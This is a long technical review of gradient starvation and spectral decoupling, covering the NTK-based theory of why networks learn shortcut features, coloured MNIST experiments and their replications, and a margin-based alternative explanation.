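|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.40 | 250 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.091 | 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 | 8,100 |

These times are rough, because a real network has many interacting neurons. In a simulated network with ten neurons and 10% exceptions, the XOR weights stayed small in the run the paper plots. With a larger share of exceptions, several neurons learned XOR around step 500.

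The XOR result supports the mechanism more directly than Theorem 2 does, since it involves a recognisable shortcut and a network that learns its own features. But it shows only a delay in learning the stable feature, and the network trains on each example only once, so it cannot memorise exceptions to the shortcut as it could with a fixed training set. The proof also covers only two-layer networks with one shortcut and one stable feature.

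Training on random batches may also affect which feature a network learns. Li and colleagues model training as an evolutionary game, in which each example pushes the network towards either the shortcut or the stable feature, and whichever kind of push lowers the loss more becomes more common. In their model, the network ends up with the shortcut if it trains on the whole dataset at every step, but with the stable feature if it trains on small random batches. On coloured MNIST with added noise, the network's gradients still separated the images by colour after whole-dataset training, but by digit class after training with batches of 128.

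This doesn't conflict with the XOR theorem, which requires batches so large that each step is close to one computed on the whole dataset. It is weaker evidence about gradient starvation, though, because the model assumes that the network contains separate parts for the two features and uses squared error, which causes no coupling between features in the linearised theory. If shortcuts can also dominate with squared error, cross-entropy may not be the only cause.

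Inputs unrelated to the label can also hinder learning. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, trained networks on a task with many irrelevant inputs and no shortcut. On the hardest examples, none of the 20 optimiser settings they tried beat chance. When they kept the irrelevant inputs but froze the first-layer weights attached to them, accuracy rose to between 68% and 71% for the three optimisers tested. Hiding those inputs after normal training didn't help. One possible explanation is that the network lowers its loss by fitting chance patterns in the irrelevant inputs, which leaves less signal for learning the real rule, but the experiment didn't test this.

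Researchers have since applied the term to other mechanisms. In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) use it for transformers, the networks behind large language models, where the signal fades because attention concentrates on the wrong words.

In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the network usually learned the weaker feature eventually. With unlimited fresh data, it learned the stable feature perfectly even when the shortcut agreed with that feature 99% of the time. Different groups of neurons handled the two features, and the shortcut's neurons stayed active after the network had learned the stable one. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data made the network more accurate on examples where the shortcut was wrong, mainly by reducing the weights on the shortcut's neurons. A network can therefore fail on those examples even after learning the stable feature, because its last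 layer gives the shortcut too much weight.

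## What exactly does the logit penalty decouple?

In the linearised theory, features interact through the dual equation's matrix US²Uᵀ, which contains their strengths. Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the logits removes the strengths from that equation, so the network's final response to a feature no longer depends on how strong that feature or any other is. This result applies only to the training examples at the end of training. The penalty doesn't make the network learn weak features sooner or determine how it responds to new inputs.

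### How the strengths cancel

An appendix to *Gradient Starvation* derives the penalty by working backwards from the dual equation. The strengths appear there because weight decay penalises ‖θ‖², the squared distance the parameters have moved. A penalty on ‖SVᵀθ‖² would remove them. But SVᵀθ is just the list of responses z, and z has the same length as the list of logits because the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors:

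‖SVᵀθ‖² = ‖z‖² = ‖ŷ‖².

The required penalty is therefore the squared logits. A response of size z_j adds λz_j²/2 to it, whereas with weight decay it added λz_j²/(2s_j²).

The rest of the derivation follows the same steps as before. For fixed α, the quantity to minimise over θ is

Σ H(α_i) − αᵀUSVᵀθ + (λ/2)·‖SVᵀθ‖².

Setting its derivative to zero gives θ = (1/λ)·VS⁻¹Uᵀα. With weight decay, the same step gave θ = (1/λ)·VSUᵀα. Weight decay moves the parameters further along strong features, which also have more effect per unit moved, so strength counts twice. With SD, the parameters move less along strong features, by exactly enough to offset their larger effect. Substituting the new θ back leaves

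maximise Σ [H(α_i) − α_i²/(2λ)],

and following the gradient uphill gives

dα_i/dt = η·[log((1 − α_i)/α_i) − α_i/λ].

No other example appears in the equation for α_i, and neither do U and S.

*Gradient Starvation* notes that this holds for any initial coupling, without simplifying assumptions. But every feature must have a strength above zero, or S⁻¹ doesn't exist. There must also be as many features as training examples, which means the linearised network can fit any set of training outputs. A very wide network usually meets both conditions, but a small linear model doesn't. With fewer features than examples, the last term becomes (1/λ)·Σ_k (UUᵀ)_ik·α_k, so the examples still affect one another. The strengths drop out even then, because we can write the whole loss in terms of U and z.

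Puli and colleagues built a simple linear task on which SD works even though the task violates the SD paper's assumption that U is close to the identity matrix. They conclude that the theory doesn't explain SD's success there. They are right about the starvation theorem, which needs that assumption, but the cancellation of feature strengths doesn't need it. Their task has 1,000 examples and 300 inputs, so SD leaves the examples coupled but still cancels the feature strengths.

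### Every example ends at the same margin

The equation for α_i stops changing when log((1 − α_i)/α_i) = α_i/λ. At the optimum, the left side is the example's margin and α_i is 1/(1 + exp(m_i)), so the condition is

1/(1 + exp(m_i)) = λm_i.

This is the equation for the preferred margin, and it is the same for every example. All the training examples therefore end at the same margin m\*. Since z = Uᵀm, the response to feature j is

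z_j\* = m\* × (u_1j + u_2j + …),

or m\* times the sum of column j of U.

The column sum measures how consistently the feature pushes examples towards their correct labels. If a feature has equal weight on all n examples and pushes a share p of them the right way, its column sum is (2p − 1)·√n. This is 0.8√n for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 0.2√n for one right 60% of the time. SD therefore makes the network's response to a feature depend on the feature's agreement with the training labels instead of on its strength. The network still doesn't use all its features equally, and a shortcut that is usually right in the training data still gets a large response.

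We can derive the same end point without the dual or the linearised network. The SD loss is a sum of separate terms, one per example, and each is lowest at m\*. Any network flexible enough to fit every training output therefore minimises the loss by giving every example that margin. The same reasoning applies to squared error and label smoothing, whose loss on each example is also lowest at a finite margin. In this idealised setting, their end points don't depend on the strengths either, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer SD to them.

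Keeping some weight decay alongside SD makes the penalty depend on the feature strengths s_j again. If μ is the weight-decay coefficient, a response z_j adds (λ + μ/s_j²)·z_j²/2 to the total penalty. The μ/s_j² term is small for strong features and large for weak ones, so it penalizes most heavily the features that SD is supposed to help.

The variant with a target γ also decouples the examples, as *Gradient Starvation* states, but it equalizes their margins only within each class. With the tuned CelebA values and the same reading of the formula as before, the margins would settle at about 1.6 in the first class and about 4.0 in the second.

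### A case with two training examples

*Gradient Starvation* illustrates the theory with two training examples and two features. The matrix U has these entries:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Example 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Feature 1 helps on both examples, while feature 2 helps on the second and hurts on the first. The column sums are 1.4 and 0.2. The paper holds the strength of feature 2 at 2 and raises the strength of feature 1 from 2 to 6. The table gives the final responses with λ = 1 for both penalties.

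| Strength of feature 1 | Weight decay: z₁ | Weight decay: z₂ | Ratio | SD: z₁ | SD: z₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.21 | 7 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 7 |
| 3 | 2.19 | 0.20 | 11 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 7 |
| 4 | 2.76 | 0.19 | 15 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 7 |
| 5 | 3.23 | 0.17 | 19 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 7 |
| 6 | 3.62 | 0.16 | 23 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 7 |

The SD values follow directly from the formula. When λ = 1 the preferred margin is 0.401, and multiplying it by 1.4 and 0.2 gives 0.56 and 0.08. With weight decay there is no such shortcut, and we have to solve two coupled equations:

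z₁ = (s₁²/λ)·(0.8α₁ + 0.6α₂),
z₂ = (s₂²/λ)·(−0.6α₁ + 0.8α₂).

At s₁ = 6 the solution gives the two examples margins of 2.80 and 2.30, with remaining signals of 0.057 and 0.091.

With weight decay, the response to the weak feature falls by about a quarter as the strong one gets stronger. This is a mild case of starvation under the formal definition. Most of the change in the ratio comes from the response to the strong feature, which grows to two and a half times its original size. The distortion also depends on the weight decay coefficient λ. When λ is 0.01 instead of 1, the ratio at s₁ = 6 is about 15.

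SD holds the ratio of the two responses at 7, but at λ = 1 it shrinks both. The response to the weak feature is then 0.08, lower than any of the weight-decay values. The weak feature benefits only if we allow larger logits. If we lower the SD penalty weight to about 0.027, the response to the strong feature rises to 3.62, the same as with weight decay at s₁ = 6. The response to the weak feature is then 0.52, more than three times its weight-decay value.

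### Strong features still come first

Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters, and the dual equation describes a different process. By the chain rule, gradient descent on the SD loss changes the margins of a linearised network according to

dm/dt = η·US²Uᵀ·(σ(−m) − λm),

where σ(−m) = 1/(1 + exp(m)) is the training signal. The matrix US²Uᵀ is still there. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give the general form of this equation, in which the loss determines the push on each output and the kernel ΦΦᵀ converts those pushes into changes. SD alters only the push. For a single feature,

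dz_j/dt = η·s_j²·Σ_i u_ij·(σ(−m_i) − λm_i),

so the speed at which the network learns a feature still grows with the square of its strength.

In the two-example case with s₁ = 6 and λ = 1, the response to the strong feature at first grows 63 times as fast as the response to the weak one. A factor of 7 comes from the column sums and a factor of 9 from the squared strengths. When the strong feature's response has reached 90% of its final value, the weak one's has reached only about 23%, and the ratio between the two responses is still about 28. The ratio settles at 7 only if training continues long enough.

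A small penalty weight makes convergence much slower. Close to the end point, the remaining gap in response j shrinks at a rate of roughly η·s_j²·λ(1 + m\*). For λ = 0.00002, the smallest value in the earlier table of preferred margins, this rate is about 220 times slower than for λ = 0.01. A network trained for a fixed number of steps may stop well before the weak features catch up, and the theorem does not cover its state at that point.

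The dual process and real training end at the same point, but their paths can differ a great deal. At the start of real training, every margin is zero and every signal is 0.5. Putting α = 0.5 into the dual formula for the parameters gives a margin of α/λ, which is 50 when λ = 0.01. The margin would then fall to 3.4 in the dual process, whereas in real training it rises to that value from zero.

The word "decoupling" describes the end point better than the learning process. With SD, the network can still learn the shortcut first. If SD works as the theory suggests, it keeps a training signal available afterwards, when ordinary training would have almost none left.

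### New inputs

The formula for z_j\* describes what the network does on its training examples, but a shortcut causes trouble on other inputs. For a new input x, the linearised network's logit is

f(x) = Σ_j (z_j/s_j)·g_j(x),

where g_j(x) is the change in the logit for x when the parameters move one unit along feature j. For training example i, this change is y_i·s_j·u_ij, so the strength cancels and only U and z remain. A new input has its own values of g_j, and in general nothing cancels.

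We can test this on the two-example case. Take a new input with the same label as example 2 and the same contribution from feature 2, but with feature 1 pointing the wrong way, as a shortcut might in a new setting. Its margin under SD is

−0.6 × 0.56 + 0.8 × 0.08 = −0.27,

so the network gets it wrong. With weight decay and s₁ = 6, the margin is −2.05. SD has made the mistake much less confident, raising the probability of the correct label from 0.11 to 0.43, but it hasn't corrected it. Changing the penalty weight wouldn't help either, because the margin is −0.68 times m\* for every λ. For the weak feature to decide the prediction, it would need a larger column sum, which depends on the data and the network and not on the penalty.

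When a network has more parameters than training examples, the SD penalty determines even less about it. Some changes to the parameters affect the logits for new inputs without affecting any training logit. These changes don't alter the penalty, so many different networks can give every training example the margin m\*, and the predictions for new inputs depend on which of these networks training reaches. For instance, Lim and colleagues show that under a very heavy SD penalty, a linear network approaches the solution that squared-error training would give.

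### NTK features and human features

In a typical dataset with a shortcut, the shortcut and the stable feature can't exactly match two separate NTK features. Both agree with the label on most examples, so they affect the margins in similar patterns, whereas the columns of U must be perpendicular to one another. The theory's claim about "features" is therefore less useful than it would be if each were its own NTK feature.

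Consider a linear model of the chess book with two inputs. The arrow has size 10 and is right on 90% of pages, while a pattern of pieces has size 1 and is always right. For a large number of pages n, the singular value decomposition gives these two features:

| | Weight on arrow | Weight on pattern | Strength | Change in margin where arrow is right | Change in margin where arrow is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
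| Feature 1 | 0.997 | 0.080 | 10.0√n | +10.0 | −9.9 |
| Feature 2 | −0.080 | 0.997 | 0.6√n | +0.2 | +1.8 |

Feature 1 is almost the same as the arrow. Feature 2 has weights similar to the pattern's, but it affects the pages quite differently. The pattern alone would raise every margin by 1, while feature 2 raises the margin nine times as much on the pages where the arrow is wrong as on the others. Feature 2 is therefore closer to what the pattern adds to the arrow than to the pattern itself.

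The responses are also hard to interpret in human terms. In this model, every page can have the same margin only if the arrow has no weight, so SD ends with a model that ignores the arrow. But the column sums are 0.80√n for feature 1 and 0.60√n for feature 2, so this model responds more to feature 1, the arrow-like feature, than to feature 2. That response comes entirely from the small weight of 0.080 on the pattern, multiplied by a large strength. A large response to an NTK feature that resembles the shortcut therefore doesn't show that the network relies on the shortcut.

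In image classifiers, NTK features match human ones to varying degrees. Lim and colleagues mapped the pixels that mattered most to each feature in two-layer convolutional networks. The strongest features often fell on the shortcut: a small patch added to the corner of a digit, the background behind a bird, or the edges of a face when the task was to classify hair colour. In a separate test with a fully connected network, the labels implied by the patch on the digits lined up more closely with the strongest features when the patch was enlarged from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels.

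The match also depends on the network's starting parameters. Lim and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, to tell dogs from cats in a dataset where most cats were dark and most dogs were light. In a network with random starting parameters, the strongest features matched a labelling based partly on colour more closely than they matched the true labels. In a network already trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes dogs and cats, they matched the true labels more closely. So a property of the data can be a strong feature for one network and a weak one for another.

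Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, examined the NTK features of several network designs on photographs of cars and aeroplanes. One of the five strongest features seemed to represent the image's dominant colour and another its horizontal edges. Many weaker features predicted the class better than chance but looked random to people, and tiny changes to the image made them fail, while the strongest features tended to survive such changes. So on ordinary photographs, a strong feature may be a sensible one to use, and some of the weak features from which SD removes the extra penalty are fragile. The cancellation applies to all features alike, whether they are shortcuts or stable features.

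### Ordinary networks

*Gradient Starvation* answers doubts about the linearised setting by pointing to its experiments, which all train ordinary networks. It says that analysing a simplified case and then testing the conclusions more generally is common practice.

The two settings differ considerably. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel of a deep convolutional network while it learned to classify small photographs. The kernel's direction changed substantially early in training and more slowly later, while its size kept growing. U, S and V therefore all change as such a network learns. Li and colleagues found that their network learned colour quickly on the coloured digits, and that digit class became dominant only later. They argue that the NTK framework can't describe this kind of change because it treats the features as frozen.

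The reply addresses the worry that SD might help only in impossibly wide networks well, but it explains less well why SD helps. Equal margins still minimize the loss in an ordinary network if the network is flexible enough to fit every training output. But the responses at that minimum depend on the final U, and so on which features the network has built by then. Since the network still learns strong features first, their strength can influence the features that develop later, even though it no longer appears in the formula for the end point. The paper's only direct check that changing one feature's strength leaves the final response to another unchanged is the two-example case, where U is fixed by construction.

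## In coloured MNIST, how do digits come to outweigh colour?

*Gradient Starvation* gives its most detailed evidence about shortcuts using coloured MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits. Colour predicts the label in the training images but is misleading in the test images. Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. To score that well, the network had to follow the digit's shape when shape and colour disagreed, even though colour is right more often in those cases in the training data.

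### The dataset

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced coloured MNIST, which adapts the standard MNIST digits. The task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 (label −1) from 5 to 9 (label +1). The labels of a random 25% of images are flipped, then each digit is coloured to agree with its resulting label at a fixed rate. The rate is 90% in one training environment and 80% in another, each with 25,000 images, and 10% in the test environment.

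Shape therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time in both training and testing. Colour agrees with it 85% of the time in the pooled training data but only 10% in testing. Since the flips are random, a network that recognises every digit and ignores colour scores 75%, which *Fishr* (2021) gives as the target for an ideal model. Because of this noise, the next section's theorem about perfect stable features does not apply to the dataset.

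*Gradient Starvation* reports these accuracies, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| IRM | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| SD | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Greyscale oracle | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The oracle is a network trained in the ordinary way on images without colour. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for learning internal features on which the same final classifier works best in every training environment. Risk extrapolation (REx), from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), penalises differences between the losses in the environments. Both methods require a label for the environment each training image came from. SD doesn't need these labels because it pools the two environments into one training set, and *Gradient Starvation* calls SD's result remarkable for that reason.

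No rule that uses only colour and shape can exceed 85% accuracy on the pooled training data, so the ERM network must have memorised individual images to reach 91.1%. It correctly classified at least 41% of the training images whose colour was misleading. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, ERM reached 87.4% in training and 17.1% in testing. The ERM network in *Gradient Starvation* had no weight decay, which may be why it fitted its training images more closely than the one in *Invariant Risk Minimization*.

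### How much does colour affect the decisions?

Test accuracy alone isn't enough to show that a network uses shape, because colour is wrong on 90% of test images. A network that followed colour on a random 27% of images and gave the opposite answer on the rest would score 68% in testing without using shape at all. But the same network would score only 34% in training, and SD scores 70%, so SD can't be doing this.

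We can use the two accuracies together to estimate how much colour matters. Let R be a network's accuracy on images where colour agrees with the label, and W its accuracy where colour disagrees. If both are the same for training and test images, then

training accuracy = 0.85R + 0.15W,
test accuracy = 0.10R + 0.90W.

Solving these for each method gives:

| Method | Accuracy where colour is right (R) | Accuracy where colour is wrong (W) | Difference |
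|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 71.2% | 66.6% | 4.5 points |
| REx | 72.1% | 68.3% | 3.7 points |
| SD | 70.3% | 68.2% | 2.1 points |
| Greyscale oracle | 73.6% | 72.9% | 0.7 points |

The oracle never sees colour, so its 0.7 points must come from a slightly closer fit to the training images or from chance. For ERM, the equations give an R of 105%, which is impossible and reflects ERM's memorisation. The other three methods differ by no more than their variation between runs. Colour seems to have changed very few of SD's decisions, perhaps no more than for IRM.

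### The four-probe test

*Gradient Starvation* argues that the network trained with SD learned both colour and shape, and that shape prevails at test time. On this account, SD did not need separate environments because the network never learned to ignore colour. To check this, the researchers tested one trained network per method on four kinds of image: greyscale digits, coloured digits, blank grey images, and blank coloured images. In both coloured sets, colour had the same misleading relation to the label as in the test environment.

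| | ERM | SD | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on colour alone | 9.4% | 9.4% | 49.6% |
| Entropy on colour alone | 0.00 | 0.41 | not quoted in the text |
| Accuracy on coloured digits | 23.9% | 67.2% | not quoted in the text |

ERM and SD both got colour-only images wrong about nine times in ten, so both had learned the training relation between colour and label. ERM's confidence in these wrong answers was almost total, while SD's was much lower. Adding the digits helped SD far more than ERM. *Gradient Starvation* infers that SD's response to colour is weak enough for shape to outweigh it. IRM was at chance on colour alone, and the paper concludes that IRM ignores colour.

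If the entropies use natural logarithms, as is usual in PyTorch, an entropy that rounds to 0.00 means a logit above 7. Shape would have to contribute more than 7 in the other direction to change the answer. An entropy of 0.41 corresponds to a probability of about 0.86, or a logit of 1.8, which shape could overcome more easily.

But SD's logit of 1.8 from colour alone was about right for the training data, while ERM's was far too high. Colour predicted the label correctly on 85% of the training images, which justifies a logit of 1.7. Shape did so on only 75%, which justifies a logit of 1.1. If each feature had contributed what the data justify, colour would still have outweighed shape.

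One possible explanation is that colour contributes less to the logit on a real digit than on a blank image. Most of a digit image is black. If the researchers filled the whole blank image with colour, it contained several times as much colour as a digit does, and the network may have responded more strongly. Recolouring the same digit and measuring the change in its logit would test this directly. Entropy on blank images can't replace that measurement, because the network never trained on blank images.

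Accuracy on colour alone is also a coarse measure. If all the blank images of one colour are identical, the network sees only two inputs, and its score depends only on its answer to each. Following the training relation gives about 10%, reversing it gives about 90%, and giving both colours the same answer gives about 50%. If SD and ERM both follow the training relation, they get the same score even if one responds much more strongly to colour than the other. IRM's 49.6% fits a network that gives both colours the same answer, but such a network could still have a slightly higher logit for one colour than for the other.

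As with the brightened dogs and darkened cats, the coloured probes don't show whether ERM failed to learn shape or learned it but gave it too little weight. Greyscale digits test this better, although they too look unlike anything in the training set. *Gradient Starvation* says the mechanism needs more theoretical work.

### What the training data favour

In the pooled training data, colour favours the label it indicates by odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or 5.7 to 1. Shape favours the label it indicates by 3 to 1. Colour and shape are independent given the label, so we can multiply their odds when they agree and divide them when they conflict.

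Digit and colour agree on 67.5% of training images, where their shared answer has odds of 17 to 1 and is right 94% of the time. On the other 32.5% they conflict, and colour's answer has odds of 5.7 to 3, or about 1.9 to 1, and is right 65% of the time. So the best prediction for new images of the same kind follows colour whenever the two conflict. The plain SD penalty doesn't change this ideal decision, whatever its weight.

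The network trained with SD instead followed shape when shape and colour conflicted, so its training accuracy was about 15 points lower than colour alone would give. The table compares the lowest SD loss that each simple rule can reach, using λ = 1 and assuming that the network reads every digit correctly.

| Rule | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Lowest SD loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always output zero | 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
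| Use shape only | 75% | 75% | 0.668 |
| Use colour only | 85% | 10% | 0.644 |
| Use both, in the best proportion | 85% | 10% | 0.637 |
| Memorise every label | 100% | depends on the network | 0.593 |

The colour-only rule has a lower SD loss than the shape-only rule, so a network that follows shape has not found the best combination of the two. It also hasn't reached the end point of the decoupling theorem, where all margins are equal and positive. That would mean 100% training accuracy, but SD's network got 30% of its training images wrong, so 30% of its margins were negative.

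The theorem therefore doesn't explain this result. Because the training set is finite, a network trained with SD could in principle depart from the ideal decision by memorising the exceptions, but the low training accuracy shows that it memorised few of them. The result is more likely due to when the penalty started, how strong it was, and when training stopped.

### How heavy was the penalty?

The appendix to *Gradient Starvation* gives a penalty coefficient of 0.00002. Its effect depends on how the program combined the examples. The paper's formula sums both cross-entropy and the penalty over the training set, which makes λ 0.00002 for each example and the preferred margin 8.7. But programs often average cross-entropy over the examples. If this one did so and summed the squared logits over all 50,000 images, λ for each example would be 50,000 × 0.00002 = 1, and the preferred margin would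 be 0.4. With batches of 25,000, the size in the IRM set-up that *Fishr* describes, λ would be 0.5 and the preferred margin 0.7.

The results suggest a heavy penalty. The penalty is the only listed difference between ERM and SD, which used the same network size, learning rate and number of steps, and no weight decay. With λ = 0.00002, the penalty would push an example with a margin of 3 down by 0.00006, while cross-entropy would push it up by 0.047, nearly 800 times as much. Such a weak penalty seems unlikely to have cut training accuracy from 91% to 70% in the remaining steps. With λ = 1, the downward push at the same margin is 3, which could easily have done so.

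The entropy on colour alone seems to be evidence for the opposite. An ideal network with λ = 1 would have a logit of only 0.28 for colour alone, and an entropy of 0.68 instead of 0.41. But the logit could be much higher on blank images filled with colour than on digits, so this evidence is weaker than the fall in training accuracy.

### Replications

Two other groups have repeated the experiment. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, compared nine methods, including SD, on the original dataset. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) used SD as one of several baselines for a new method. Both tried SD from random starting weights and again after a period of ordinary training. The table gives test accuracies.

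| | SD from random start | SD after ordinary training | ERM | Greyscale oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradient Starvation* | not reported | 68.4% | 23.7% | 73.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 49.8% | 65.5% | 27.3% | 72.1% |
| *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* | 49.4% | 70.3% | 27.9% | 72.1% |

The main result holds up. After ordinary training, SD gets within about two to seven points of the oracle, and differences in the basic set-up are unlikely to explain SD's gain of around 40 points over ERM. In the supplement to a paper on large learning rates, Barsbey (2025) found that changing the learning rate moved a fully connected network's accuracy on coloured MNIST by only about 4 points.

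From a random start, however, SD does no better than guessing. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, the best network may have learned nothing. They used test accuracy to choose how many epochs (passes through the training data) to train for, and zero was one of the options. On this test set an untrained network scores about 50%, much better than one that has learned to follow colour.

Zhang and colleagues also plotted the penalties for a simplified two-feature problem. The penalties of SD, IRM and REx are all low when the network's outputs are close to zero, where a randomly initialised network begins. They argue this is why random starts do so badly.

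The length of the ordinary training matters too. Zhang and colleagues tried between 0 and 250 epochs before switching to each method, and found that too many could lower the final test accuracy by more than 20 points. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports stopping ordinary training after 150 epochs on a version of coloured MNIST with 25% label noise, because more would have severely hurt performance.

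These results suggest that SD needs an initial period of ordinary training. This complicates the gradient starvation explanation, because if ordinary training simply kept the network from learning shape, starting with it should do harm. The network probably learns something about digits in this early phase, even while its predictions still depend mainly on colour.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this. They first built a network whose internal features covered both colour and shape, then froze those features. Ordinary training on top of the frozen features gave a test accuracy of 35.6%, while SD gave 70.4%. Since the features were frozen, SD must have changed how much weight each one received. Reweighting alone was enough for SD's best score on this dataset, though SD may still help a network learn new features in other cases.

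### Why timing could decide the result

*Gradient Starvation* switched the penalty on at step 450 of 2,000. A simple model suggests why this delay might matter so much. Suppose the logit is the sum of a colour part, +C or −C, and a shape part, +S or −S. Ordinary training ends with C = 1.73 and S = 1.10, the logarithms of the odds 5.7 and 3. Suppose also that C responds ten times as fast as S to the same push, because colour is the stronger feature. The table shows what happens, in arbitrary units of time, after we switch on a penalty with λ = 1.

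| Time since the penalty began | Colour part C | Shape part S | Which decides a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 1.10 | colour |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.96 | shape |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.43 | shape |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.15 | colour |
| End of training | 0.24 | 0.12 | colour |

The penalty shrinks both parts, but colour shrinks much faster, for the same reason that the network learns colour first. Shape overtakes colour at about time 0.04 and stays ahead until about time 2. If training stopped in that window, the network would follow shape and score close to 75% on the test set. With more training, the network returns to colour, as the loss requires.

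This is a conjecture about the real experiment, but it fits several of the findings. A network that starts from random weights has no response to shape to preserve, and colour outweighs shape throughout training. The conjecture also fits the frozen-feature result, since the model needs no new features. A network that starts with shape alone should eventually drift towards colour.

Zhang and colleagues observed such a drift. They trained a network on images without the colour cue, so that it had learned only shape, and then continued with SD on the coloured images. Its test accuracy fell. Other methods drifted too. In a second version of the test, which started from the frozen features, most methods held up, but SD still moved away from the correct solution. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to SD's penalty on the logits. They used the heaviest penalty in their range for the shape-only start,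 so a lighter one might have caused less drift.

The drift is hard to reconcile with the idea that SD gives shape a lasting advantage. If the penalty worked by keeping a training signal available for shape, a network that already used shape would be unlikely to stop using it. However, the simple model leaves out memorisation and cannot explain why too much ordinary training does harm. Continuing the original SD run far beyond step 2,000 would help distinguish the two accounts. If test accuracy stayed near 68%, that would count against the conjecture about a temporary window.

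*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* fixed the schedule for SD at 400 steps of ordinary training and 1,000 in total, rather than picking the best moment within each run. Its 70.3% therefore shows that the window, if there is one, can be wide enough to hit reliably. But the learning rate fell gradually during these runs, which would also slow any return to colour.

### Tuning on the test environment

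*Gradient Starvation* acknowledges using the test environment to choose its settings, and describes the experiment as a probe of how much control SD gives over what a network learns. Its web summary more bluntly calls the practice "indeed cheating". The settings for IRM and REx also came from the test environment, so comparing SD with them is fairer than comparing it with a method whose settings were chosen without that environment.

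Choosing settings this way can inflate a score by favouring lucky runs. For SD, Zhang and colleagues could pick from up to 625 combinations of penalty weight, stopping point and length of ordinary training. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* reduced this problem by choosing settings on one set of test-environment images and reporting accuracy on another. It got a similar result, which suggests luck wasn't the main reason for SD's success.

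The larger problem is that the test environment reveals which feature is the shortcut. If we chose settings on held-out images with the same mix of colours as the training set, a network that follows colour would score 85% and one that follows shape 75%, so we would choose ERM's network over SD's. Judging by the worse of the two training environments wouldn't help, because a network that follows colour would still score 80% there. We would prefer the network that follows shape only if we used the test environment or already believed that colour was irrelevant.

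*Gradient Starvation* reports that step 450, where its search placed the start of the penalty, is also where the network begins to overfit in the ordinary sense. A user could detect this overfitting without the test environment and use it to decide when to start the penalty, but not how heavy to make it or when to stop. If the simple model above is right, those two choices matter just as much.

SD still lacks a convincing result on coloured MNIST when its settings are chosen using only the training environments. Results for similar methods are not encouraging. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* reports that REx, IRM and ERM performed comparably on standard benchmarks including coloured MNIST, even though REx and IRM do far better than ERM in the usual version of the experiment.

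Zhang and colleagues also made an inverse version of the dataset, in which shape predicts the training labels better than colour does. With frozen features covering both shape and colour, SD scored 81.9% on this version and ERM 71.7%. This result is easier to explain, since shape is the better predictor in the training data. It also shows that SD doesn't just switch to whichever feature is harder to learn. A method that did look for the second-easiest feature scored 70.9% on the original dataset but only 51.0% on the inverse one.

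But for SD, Zhang and colleagues searched penalty weights from 10 to 1,000 on the original dataset and from 0.05 to 5 on the inverse one, a range 200 times lower. If these weights multiply the average squared logit, the preferred margin on the original dataset was at most about 0.05. Someone who did not know which feature was stable would not know which range to search.

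## Does the penalty work by evening out margins instead?

Puli and colleagues agree that spectral decoupling reduces reliance on shortcuts, but they explain it differently. They argue that ordinary training causes shortcut learning because, among the classifiers that fit the training data, it moves towards the one whose smallest margin is largest relative to the size of its weights. That classifier can depend mainly on a shortcut even when another feature predicts every label perfectly. On this account, spectral decoupling helps because it favours equal margins instead of large ones.

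### A task in which the shortcut adds nothing

On coloured MNIST, colour carries information that shape lacks, so even an ideal model would use it. Puli and colleagues study tasks where the shortcut adds no information. In a photograph of a face, for example, hair colour determines whether the person is blond, so knowing their gender as well doesn't help. A network could reach zero loss using hair colour alone, but ordinary training still produces networks that rely on gender.

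They study the problem with a linear model in which each example has d inputs:

- The first input is the shortcut, Bz. B is a constant above 1, and z is +1 or −1 and equals the label y on 90% of training examples.
- The second input is the stable feature, which equals y on every example.
- The other d − 2 inputs are random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of everything else.

The factor B makes the shortcut quick to learn. With B = 10, the shortcut's contribution to the average margin at first grows about 64 times as fast as the stable feature's. In the test data, z equals y on only 10% of examples.

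Puli and colleagues trained this model on 1,000 examples with B = 10 and d = 300. It classified every training example correctly and reached a loss of around 10⁻⁹, but it classified fewer than 40% of the test examples correctly. Its test accuracy was about 90% on examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% on the exceptions, where the shortcut disagreed. The model had fitted the exceptions in the training set by using their noise, which is different in every new example.

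### Why ordinary training seeks a large margin

The perfect feature makes the training data linearly separable. Soudry and colleagues showed that in this case the weights grow without limit under gradient descent, while their direction approaches that of the *max-margin classifier*. Among the classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, this is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

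This happens because an example's training signal fades roughly exponentially as its margin grows. An example with a margin of 10 provides about 7 times as much signal as one with a margin of 12. If all the weights double, the margins become 20 and 24, and the ratio rises to about 55. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to determine almost every update, and each update raises those margins.

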